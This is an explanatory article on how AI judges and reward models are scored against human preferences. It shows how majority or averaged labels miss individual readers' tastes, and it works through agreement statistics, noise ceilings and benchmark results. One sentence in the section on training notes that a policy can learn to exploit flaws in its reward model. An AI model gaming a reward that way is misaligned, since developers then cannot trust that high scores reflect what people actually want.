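# AI judges that match majority taste but not individual readers

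## What an AI judge predicts, and whose taste it is scored against

An AI judge is a language model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, in place of a person. Researchers and companies use AI judges to compare chatbots, build training data and provide feedback for training new models. Much of the appeal is the low price. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. When a question has a right answer, anyone can check the judge against it. Stories, ideas and open-ended advice have no right answer, so researchers check the judge against people's preferences, which differ from person to person.

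Suppose 25 readers each compare two short stories, a ghost story and a comic one, and fifteen prefer the ghost story while ten prefer the comic one. An AI judge that picks the ghost story agrees with the majority but with only 60% of the individual readers. No judge that gives everyone the same verdict can do better on this pair, because picking the comic story would match only ten readers. Over a hundred pairs that split this way, a judge could match the majority every time and still be wrong about 40% of individual preferences.

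### Majority, average, person

A researcher who scores a judge therefore has to choose a target. The majority's choice and one named person's choice already differ in the example. The average rating is a third option, and it can disagree with both. Suppose the same readers rate the stories from 1 to 5. The fifteen who prefer the ghost story give it a 4 and the comic story a 3. The other ten give the ghost story a 1 and the comic story a 5. The comic story then averages 3.8 and the ghost story 2.8, even though the majority still prefers the ghost story.

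There is a decent argument for scoring a judge against the average rating. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared automatic scores with the average human rating because answers preferred by different people often have similar averages, which suggests that those answers are about equally good. A scoring system that rates one of them far above the others then overvalues it. However, an average near 3 can come from 25 lukewarm readers or from 25 readers split between 1s and 5s.

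For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators (people whose ratings or choices become data) and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched that particular annotator's choice. Predicting an individual's choice is harder than predicting an average, because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to one rater, both stable private taste and noise.

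### What makes content subjective

Subjective content is content on which competent people can disagree without either being mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) illustrate it with wine. If two people disagree about whether a wine is tasty, neither is wrong, but if they disagree about whether it comes from Oregon, one of them is. Not every philosopher accepts that such disagreement is faultless. Kolbel, in *Faultless disagreement*, sets out a simple argument that it is impossible, then rejects one of the premises and accepts a form of relativism. The measurement problem remains whether or not faultless disagreement is possible. Even if ten of the 25 readers were mistaken about the comic story, nobody has a procedure for showing it, and the judge would still have failed to predict their opinions.

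Many requests mix taste with fact. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators split over two answers to a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Whether the recipe would produce edible beans is a question of fact, but the choice between two nonsense verses is a matter of taste.

### The prompted judge

The simplest AI judge is an ordinary chatbot with instructions. It either scores one text, say from 1 to 10, or picks the better of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a format that adds a reference answer. This helps with factual questions, but a short story has no obvious reference answer.

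The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) is typical, and nearly identical to one written for MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. Its instructions are to act as an impartial judge, be as objective as possible, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short explanation and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

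Nothing in those instructions describes a reader. Someone who loves ghost stories and someone who can't stand them would submit the same text to the judge and, apart from random variation, get the same verdict. Practitioners often remove most of that variation by setting the model's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. A judge that gives the same verdict whoever the reader is can be called a consensus judge, though its verdicts may not match those of any actual majority.

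### One label per item

A reward model does a similar job. It is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a text, and developers train it on comparisons made by people or AI judges. Each training example includes a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, but doesn't include who chose between them.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA produced such labels for a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators mark each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team averages the three marks that agree most and rounds the result. If five annotators mark −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, the team drops the +2 and +3, averages the rest to −1.67, and rounds that to −2, meaning the first answer is better. The label does not reflect the two annotators who preferred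 the second answer, one of them strongly. If even the closest three marks lie more than two points apart, the team discards the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important.

The result is a consensus label, a single label made from many people's judgments by majority vote or averaging. Annotators make mistakes, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure and ambiguity among the things that shape their choices. Combining several judgments per item guards against a careless one and provides a single answer to train on, as supervised learning has traditionally required.

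But combining annotators' labels to remove mistakes also removes differences in taste. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that, across many labelling tasks, a significant proportion of annotators had agreement scores of only 0 to 0.4 with the majority label. According to the same paper, most datasets publish only the combined labels, so later users cannot identify those annotators or see what they chose. Zhang and colleagues needed help from the creators of two preference datasets to get the individual annotations. In one of them, MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which every preference was slight.

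A small panel also makes the consensus label unreliable. If 60% of readers prefer the ghost story and 40% prefer the comic one, a panel of three random readers will have a majority for the comic story about 35% of the time.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one text is preferred to the other:

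$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of the two texts. Say a reward model gives the ghost story 1.2 and the comic story 0.8. The gap is 0.4, $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67, and the probability of preferring the ghost story is 1/1.67, or about 60%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.8 would give the same 60%, because the formula uses only the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measure.

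During training, the model's penalty on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual winner. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. The score gap the model learns between the two stories depends on which records the developers kept. If they train it on all 25 choices, the penalty is lowest at a gap of ln(15/10), about 0.41, which reproduces the 60% split. If they train it only on the consensus label, "ghost story preferred", the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.4 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. This pair alone would push the model toward certainty, and only the other training pairs, or an early end to training, limit this.

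Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice. They trained one reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on every individual annotation, then tested both on pairs that most annotators had called ties. On average, the majority-label model gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of winning, compared with 58% for the model trained on every annotation.

Even if the score keeps every vote, the 60% is only the chance that a randomly drawn reader prefers the ghost story. The formula gives the same 60% for each of the ten readers who prefer the comic one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. A shared reward model averages the two signals,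 scores both answers about equally and serves neither user.

### From scores to a trained model

Developers mostly want reward models as training targets. In the loop that Lambert describes, the language model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. It also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, because the score is only a proxy and the policy can learn to exploit its flaws. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when people made the comparisons that the reward model learned from, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback when an AI judge made them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but biased. In either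 case, training uses one score for all readers, so it reinforces an answer that a minority loves only as far as that answer raises the score.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of a judge is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which its verdict matches the target. The figure means little without the chance level, the agreement expected from guessing. Uniform guessing gets 50% with two options and 33% when a tie or "neutral" is added as a third, which is the baseline He and colleagues use. An accuracy of 55% is five points above chance on a two-way choice and about 22 points above it on a three-way choice. Uniform guessing isn't always the strongest simple baseline. If a reader answers "neutral" half the time, a judge that always outputs "neutral" scores 50% on that reader.

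Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party uses each answer, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an AI judge marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect and agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of a sample of 235. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.814. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 47% agreement. The result is strong, though the task had an answer key.

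When one answer dominates, two annotators can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near zero. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 400 requests were answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same request. They agreed on 97.75% of the requests, yet kappa works out to about −0.01, because two people who accept nearly every request would agree about that often by chance.

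A high kappa also doesn't show that people share a taste, since it depends on whose judgments are included. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3, using a variant that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, and they credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. Zhang and colleagues computed the same statistic on HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, with the high-disagreement items restored, and got 0.389. The two datasets used different rating tasks, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison is consistent with a complaint in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, that teams are rewarded with high agreement scores for dropping annotators who diverge.

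For ratings rather than choices, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Pearson's version uses the numbers themselves, and Spearman's uses only their rank order. If readers' average ratings for three stories are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge's scores are 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1, even though the judge uses a different scale. For a reader who rated the stories 4, 3 and 2, the same judge's correlation is −1.

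## Why an average is easier to predict than a person

Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap between a judge's accuracy on average ratings and its accuracy on individual readers' ratings. The first step is to split a rating into parts.

### Three parts of a rating

Suppose readers would give a ghost story 3.4 out of 5 on average. Ana loves ghost stories, and if she could rate this one afresh many times, her ratings would average 4.3. Today she is tired and gives it a 4.

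The 3.4 is shared taste, the part of people's ratings that follows differences between texts on which people agree. The extra 0.9 is private taste, which is stable in Ana but not common to other readers. The last −0.3 is noise, which would come out differently on another day. For reader $i$ and story $s$:

$$\text{rating}_{is} = \text{shared}_s + \text{private}_{is} + \text{noise}_{is}$$

Real readers also differ in generosity, and some give high marks to everything. Generosity doesn't change which of two stories a reader prefers or affect a correlation, so the model can leave it out for now.

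How much each part matters depends on how much it varies from story to story. Suppose the total variance of one reader's ratings is 1, with 0.3 from shared taste, 0.4 from private taste and 0.3 from noise.

### What averaging removes

When 25 readers rate the same story, the taste they share affects every rating equally, so averaging preserves it. Differences in private taste, such as one reader loving ghosts and another finding them silly, mostly cancel out in the average. Noise mostly cancels out too.

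Averaging $n$ independent quantities divides their variance by $n$. With 25 readers, the variance from private taste falls from 0.4 to 0.016 and the variance from noise from 0.3 to 0.012. The variance from shared taste stays at 0.3, which is 91% of the average's total variance of 0.328.

Now take an ideal consensus judge, one whose score equals shared taste exactly. Its correlation with a rating, or with an average of ratings, is the square root of the share of variance that comes from shared taste:

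$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7/n}}$$

This gives 0.55 for one reader, 0.83 for the average of five readers, and 0.96 for the average of 25, even though the judge's scores are identical in all three cases.

A perfect model of one reader would output shared taste plus that reader's private taste. It would account for 0.7 of the variance in her ratings and correlate with them at √0.7, or 0.84. The remaining 0.3 is noise, which no model can predict.

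### From correlations to choices

Most tests of AI judges use choices between two texts, so it helps to turn these correlations into percentages. Take two stories at random. The judge's scores differ by some amount, and so do the reader's ratings. The judge picks the reader's favorite whenever both differences have the same sign. If the differences follow normal distributions and correlate at $r$, the chance of that is

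$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%.

| Predictor | Target | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal consensus judge | Average of 25 readers | 0.96 | 91% |
| Ideal consensus judge | One reader | 0.55 | 68% |
| Perfect model of a reader | That reader | 0.84 | 82% |
| Another reader's ratings | One reader | 0.30 | 60% |
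| A reader's own earlier ratings | That reader | 0.70 | 75% |

The ideal consensus judge predicts a reader better than another reader does, 68% against 60%, because the other reader's ratings also reflect that reader's own taste and random noise. Similarly, a perfect model of Ana would predict her next choice better than her previous choice does, because her previous choice is partly noise.

The judge mispredicts 32% of individual choices, and a perfect personal model would still mispredict 18%. So more than half of the judge's errors come from noise, and personalization could fix only the rest.

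The correlations assume that the three parts are independent of each other and that private taste is independent from one reader to the next. If all 25 readers belong to the same horror book club, their fondness for ghosts won't average out, and it will look like shared taste. What counts as shared taste therefore depends on the population the readers come from. The percentages also assume normal distributions. If readers fall into two camps with opposite preferences, the correlations still hold, but the arcsine formula is only an approximation.

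### The beholder index

Researchers can estimate the three shares by having each person rate the same items twice. In this model, the correlation between two people's ratings equals the share due to shared taste, and the correlation between one person's two sets of ratings equals the shares due to shared and private taste combined. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that ratings of how dominant faces looked correlated at 0.37 between people and 0.62 between the same person's two sets of ratings. That implies about 37% shared taste, 25% private taste and 38% noise.

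Psychologists usually do this more formally by estimating the variance due to each part. Hönekopp introduced the method for facial attractiveness in 2006, along with a summary called the beholder index:

$$b_1 = \frac{\text{private}}{\text{private} + \text{shared}}$$

An index of 0 means that all stable variation in ratings comes from shared taste, and an index of 1 means that it all comes from personal taste. Hönekopp's figure for faces was about 0.5.

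Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to abstract paintings. They recruited 95 women in two groups. One group rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces by their own taste on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. The variance in that group's ratings split as follows.

| Source of variance | Abstract art | Faces |
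|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater's generosity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Beholder index $b_1$ | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Private taste made up about three quarters of stable taste in abstract art and roughly a third in faces. A second version of the index also counts differences in how generously people rate as private taste, and gives 0.79 for abstract art and 0.44 for faces. The first version is the relevant one for an AI judge that chooses between two texts, because a generous reader and a harsh one can make the same choices.

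The ratings of any two people correlated at only 0.19 to 0.21 for the artworks, yet the panel's reliability was 0.92. Reliability here means, roughly, how well the panel's average would correlate with that of another panel of the same size. The same arithmetic as before explains how both can be true. If two people correlate at $r$, the reliability of an average over $n$ people is

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

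When two people's ratings correlate at $r = 0.2$, the average rating of a group of about 47 has a reliability of 0.92. An ideal consensus judge would correlate at about 0.96 with that average and about 0.45 with one member's ratings, so it would make the same choice as that member on 65% of pairs. A perfect personal model would reach about 82%, since participants' ratings correlated at 0.71 with their own a week later.

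Leder and colleagues told the other group to ignore their own taste and rate each item as others would, in effect acting as consensus judges. This worked well for faces, where the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98. For abstract art the correlation was 0.64, and the beholder index only fell from 0.74 to 0.68, so people disagreed about what others like almost as much as about what they liked themselves.

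### Photographs, voices and films

In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), 757 people rated the beauty of photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. The ratings of two individuals correlated at 0.40 on average.

In a follow-up, 59 people rated 45 pictures twice, and Brielmann and Pelli attributed 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to noise. These figures aren't comparable with the shares above because they squared each correlation first. The three-part model needs no squaring, since two ratings that have 40% of their variance in common correlate at 0.40. Without squaring, shared taste comes to about 40%, private taste to a little under half and noise to about an eighth. A picture's average rating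 also explained 36% of the variance in individual ratings, or about 42% after removing differences in how generously people rated, which supports the larger figure for shared taste. The noise figure is probably too low, since participants rated the pictures twice in quick succession and could remember some of their answers.

Ratings of voices are noisier. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024), 62 listeners rated 330 short recordings by 22 singers in two sessions no more than two weeks apart. Private taste made up 59% to 75% of stable taste, with the lowest share for speech directed at infants and the highest for speech directed at adults. The panel's reliability was 0.90 or higher for every style, but a listener's two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.49 on average.

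The beholder index leaves out noise, so a high value means that private taste outweighs shared taste, not that private taste is predictable. Adult-directed speech and abstract paintings both score about 0.75, yet listeners were much less consistent with themselves than the people who rated paintings.

Another common measure correlates each person's ratings with the average rating of everyone else. With enough raters, that average is close to shared taste, so the correlation is close to the best a consensus judge could do on an individual. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (Isik and Vessel, 2019) reports values between 0.31 and 0.54 for overall ratings of short films of dance and landscapes. It also cites earlier figures for still images of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. By the arcsine formula, a perfect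 consensus judge would predict about 82% of one person's choices between faces but only 60% of their choices between artworks.

An average is easy to predict only when the items differ in ways that most people notice and judge alike. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), fifteen listeners compared each pair of clips from four commercial speech generators of nearly equal quality. When the researchers randomly split the listeners into two halves, the majorities of the halves agreed on only 53% of pairs, compared with 81% on an older dataset with many audible flaws. AI-written stories that are all competent and similar may be closer to the commercial speech clips than to a mix of good and bad writing.

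### Stories, poems and jokes

There seems to be no comparable retest study of stories or poems, so nobody knows how much of readers' disagreement about them is private taste. But the available evidence suggests that shared taste is weak.

In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analyzed the largest dataset, 566,121 book ratings by 67,012 Goodreads users. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variance in ratings, and differences in readers' generosity accounted for 30.3%. They conclude that reviews contain up to ten times more information about the reviewer than about the book. However, most of that contrast comes from generosity, which has no effect on which of two books a reader prefers. The remaining variance, about 66%, mixes private taste with noise, and the data cannot separate them because people rarely rate the same book twice.

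If we set aside how generously each reader rates, the book accounts for about 5% of the remaining variance. Two readers' ratings of the same books would then correlate at about 0.05, and an ideal consensus judge would pick a given reader's favorite of two books about 57% of the time. The 57% is rough because star ratings are not normally distributed, people choose the books they read, and some rate books they haven't finished. Among experienced reviewers, the book's share of the total variance was higher but still small, at 7.7%.

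Jokes are short texts, so one person can rate many of them. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) reanalyzed ten public collections of ratings, including one in which 11,067 people rated jokes for funniness. The population's average rating had a predictive correlation of only 0.34 with one person's ratings, the weakest shared preference in the study. At that correlation, the average correctly predicts which of two jokes a person will prefer about 61% of the time.

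Higashi also found evidence that the variance left after removing shared taste and generosity is not all noise. This remainder made up 47% of the variance in a collection of facial attractiveness ratings. When Higashi split the raters into halves, the main patterns in the remainder were nearly the same in both, which wouldn't happen if it were random. This is only weak evidence about how readers rate stories.

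In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, Belfi, Vessel and Starr (2017) asked online participants to rate haiku and sonnets. Participants disagreed strongly about which poems were most appealing, though they generally agreed about whether a poem's emotion was positive or negative. In *The Influence of Sensory Modality on Aesthetic Judgments of Poetry*, Frame, Mehl and colleagues (2024) also found low agreement on appeal among 233 people who read poems, heard them or did both.

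An older dispute about poems shows how easily people confuse the average with the individual. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* recounts how the critic I. A. Richards had about 100 literature students write down their impressions of 13 poems, and concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts. A later reanalysis contradicted him, finding statistically significant agreement on 37 of 40 rating scales. Both conclusions could be right, because Richards was reading individual responses, while a test of agreement across 100 people can detect a consensus that is very weak in any one of them. If two students' ratings correlated at only 0.1, the average of 100 students' ratings would still have a reliability of 0.92.

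### The noise ceiling

A judge's accuracy on one reader's choices can't reach 100% if that reader would sometimes choose differently on a second try. The highest accuracy any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling, and estimating it requires asking the same reader the same question again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people judge AI answers. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

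The 68% is not itself the ceiling, because both of a person's choices contain noise and a perfect predictor would contain none. Two extreme cases show how far apart the numbers can be:

- **Equal doubt on every pair.** If a person picks their true favorite 80% of the time on every pair, two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 68%. A predictor that always names the true favorite is right 80% of the time.
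- **Certainty on some pairs and indifference on others.** If a person is certain on 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the other 64%, two choices again match 68% of the time. Here no predictor can beat 68%.

If the choices are independent, a self-agreement of 68% means the ceiling is between 68% and 80%. The three-part model with normal distributions gives 76%.

With 75 comparisons, chance alone could move the 68% estimate by about eleven points in either direction, and ten people are a small sample. A repeat answer of "about the same" also counts as a mismatch, so some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals. People who remembered their first choice, though, would look more consistent than they are.

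The researchers dropped the "slightly better" pairs because they were so inconsistent, then tested predictors on the "much better" pairs. A general-purpose AI judge was right on 59.6% of them, and the researchers' own trained model on 72.8%. The trained model may be close to the limit even though its score is well below 100%, because by the same reasoning as above, a self-agreement of 73.9% implies a ceiling between 74% and 85%.

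People may be more consistent when they judge AI answers on something other than preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators' ratings of how similar two answers were stayed stable when they saw the pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Similarity is closer to a matter of fact than preference is, so a ceiling measured on one kind of question shouldn't be applied to the other.

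### Numbers that look like a noise ceiling

Retests cost money, so researchers often use some other measure of human agreement as the upper limit on prediction accuracy. Several of these measures don't limit how accurately an individual's judgments can be predicted.

A model can match people's preferences more often than two people agree with each other, because it can be less noisy than either of them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. But in the worked example above, two readers agree on 60% of pairs, while the ideal consensus judge matches one reader on 68% and the average of three readers on 77%.

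Agreement between one rater and a panel's majority is inflated when the rater's own vote counts toward that majority. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of professional designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, reports that one of five raters matches the majority 74.1% of the time, and uses that figure as a ceiling for models that predict the majority. Because the calculation includes each rater's own vote in the majority, five people choosing at random would score 69%, so 74.1% indicates only slight consensus. The same caution applies to *PERSONAJUDGE*, in which the majority label of three annotators matches one annotator's own label 77% to 80% of the time.

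Split-half reliability makes human agreement look strongest. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, random halves of the human data gave almost the same results, with a reliability of about 0.97. According to the paper, this is not a ceiling on human performance. It measures how reproducible the average is, and as with Brielmann and Pelli's photographs, an average can be highly reproducible even when individuals agree only moderately.

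### Ceilings differ from person to person

Some people are more consistent than others, so a single ceiling on prediction accuracy for a whole dataset can be misleading. In the study of voices by Bruder and colleagues, the correlation between a listener's first and second ratings ranged from −0.13 to 0.78. A model would be able to predict at most about 84% of the most consistent listener's choices and about 75% of the average listener's. For the listener at −0.13, it could do no better than chance.

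*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistent annotators did not form a small, careless group that researchers could remove. It compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would vary at random. Most annotators were more consistent than random, but their scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between consistent and inconsistent annotators. This measure is looser than a retest, since two items on the same theme can deserve different ratings.

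*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of whether robots can learn what individual people want, measures each participant's consistency on the same 20 scenarios. It gives consistent participants more weight when combining results across people, but it doesn't adjust each participant's accuracy score. A direct adjustment is to divide the judge's gain over chance by the largest gain possible for that person. If chance is 50% and a reader's ceiling is 82%, a judge that is right on 68% of choices has achieved a little over half of the possible gain. For a more consistent reader with a ceiling of 95%, the same 68% is only two fifths of the possible gain.

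## How judges score against panels of readers

By the arithmetic above, a judge with no information about the reader should match a panel's average more closely than it matches any one member. Testing this requires texts that many people have judged. Some studies score the judge against the average rating, some against a crowd's vote, and a few against one person at a time, so their figures can't be compared directly.

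### Twenty-five ratings per answer

Infinity-Chat, a collection built by Jiang and colleagues, has the densest human data. Its annotated part covers 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a two-sentence advertisement for a car-cleaning service, with 15 answers and 10 pairs of answers for each. Each answer and each pair received 25 judgments, for a total of 18,750 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and 12,500 choices between paired answers. The 2,296 annotators were online workers with English as their first language, and nearly three quarters were American or British.

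The researchers compared the average ratings with three kinds of automatic score:

- **Perplexity.** For 56 language models, they measured how unpredictable each model found the answer's words, and counted predictable answers as better.
- **Reward models.** Six of them scored every answer.
- **AI judges.** Four judges rated answers from 1 to 5. These were really two models, GPT-4o and a small open model called Prometheus, each with two sets of instructions. One set asked about overall quality, the other about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

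Across all 750 answers, the average correlation with the mean human rating was 0.36 for perplexity, 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for AI judges. Perplexity, a crude measure of predictability, therefore did about as well as systems built to judge quality. Individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46. GPT-4o reached 0.43 when the instructions asked about overall quality and 0.33 with the other set of instructions.

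The AI judges did worse on pairs, where their best correlation was 0.24, compared with roughly 0.4 for the perplexity of most language models. This is probably partly because the judges scored each answer separately in whole points, so two decent answers could easily get the same score.

All of these figures use the average as the target, and the paper reports no accuracy on individual annotators. The worked example in the previous section allows a rough estimate. In that example, shared taste correlated at 0.96 with the average of 25 readers and at 0.55 with one reader. If shared taste accounts for the same proportion of Infinity-Chat's ratings, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.43 with the average would fall to about 0.25 with a single person, and it would correctly predict about 58% of that person's choices.

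### Answers that divide people

Jiang and colleagues also looked at answers of similar quality and answers that people disagreed about. The correlations dropped in both cases, and they conclude that models are less well calibrated where annotators' preferences diverge. That may be true, but selecting such answers lowers a correlation even if the judge is no worse on them.

A kitchen scale that errs by 50 grams will correctly rank a grape, an apple and a melon by weight. It will often misrank three apples, although its errors are no larger. In the same way, a judge's scores correlate less with human averages when those averages lie close together. Suppose the correlation over all answers is $r$, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the human averages to a fraction $u$ of its original size. A judge whose errors stay the same size will then have a correlation of

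$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

In one test, the researchers kept the 80%, 60% or 40% of answers whose average ratings were closest together. If the averages are normally distributed, these cuts reduce their standard deviation to about 66%, 46% and 30% of the original. The table compares the correlations they reported with the ones the formula predicts.

| Answers kept | Perplexity: reported | Predicted | Reward models: reported | Predicted | AI judges: reported | Predicted |
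|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | | 0.33 | | 0.31 | |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Some reported figures are below the prediction and others are above it. The narrower range seems to explain most, perhaps all, of the drop.

Another version of the test gave a similar result. The researchers kept the 40% of answers that were most similar within each request, so the averages could still vary between requests. The correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 for perplexity and from 0.33 to 0.30 for reward models. It fell further for AI judges, from 0.31 to 0.23.

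Selecting answers that people disagreed about also narrows the range of average ratings. The main measure of disagreement was entropy, which is highest when the 25 ratings spread evenly over the five grades. An answer with five ratings at each grade averages exactly 3, while one that averages 4.8 must have mostly 5s and so has low entropy. The most contested answers therefore tend to average near the middle of the scale. Their averages are also noisier, with a standard error of about 0.28 when the 25 ratings spread evenly, so a second panel could easily rank the same answers differently.

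The size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers measured disagreement. The reward models' correlation was −0.07 on the 30 most contested answers by entropy. It was 0.38, higher than on the full set, on the 30 most contested by the share of annotators outside the largest group. With only 30 answers, chance can move a correlation by more than 0.3 in either direction. With the overall-quality instructions, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.43 on all answers, 0.38 on the 75 with the highest entropy and 0.16 on the top 30.

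For pairs, the researchers used a different index of disagreement. If $a$ annotators prefer one answer, $b$ prefer the other and $t$ call them similar, out of $n$ in total, the index is

$$1 - \frac{\max(a,b) + t/2}{n} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{|a-b|}{n}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the same quantity rearranged, and it depends only on the margin between the two answers. A pair that splits the panel 12 to 12 with one tie scores 0.5, the maximum, and so does a pair that all 25 people call similar. A high index therefore means the margin was small, whether or not anyone disagreed.

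GPT-4o's correlation on pairs fell from 0.24 to 0.05 when the researchers dropped the 20% of pairs with the widest margins. The formula predicts a smaller drop, to about 0.16, so GPT-4o may do worse on close pairs than its overall correlation suggests. The correlation for one large Llama model's perplexity fell from 0.43 to 0.31 when they dropped the same pairs, almost exactly as predicted.

Even a clear failure on these pairs would be weak evidence about how well a judge matches individual readers, because either verdict on a 13 to 12 split contradicts roughly half the panel.

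### A Reddit community as the panel

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its target from upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others reply with short stories. It has 2,480 test pairs, and the story with more upvotes in each pair counts as the better one. One premise was "Make me cry in two sentences." The winner describes a man in bed who wishes a woman's death had been a dream, and the loser describes a first love who comes back.

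Because raw vote counts are misleading, the researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs in which the loser came within 25% of the winner's votes. They also required the winner to be the later post, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won about 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

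The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73% of pairs. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek scored in the 70s, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. Fein and colleagues also trained their own reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. The best of these, built on a language model with only 8 billion parameters, reached 78%. Models trained to write an explanation before their verdict scored 72%.

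The five-point gain suggests that this community has tastes that a general-purpose judge misses and a small model can learn. But the model isn't necessarily right about 78% of the community's members, because a vote records approval of one story rather than a choice between two. If someone upvoted both stories, upvoted neither, or saw only one, their votes don't show which they would choose. The two stories may have mostly different voters, and a story with 200 votes beats one with 100 even if many people who read both preferred the second. Dropping the close contests also makes the test easier.

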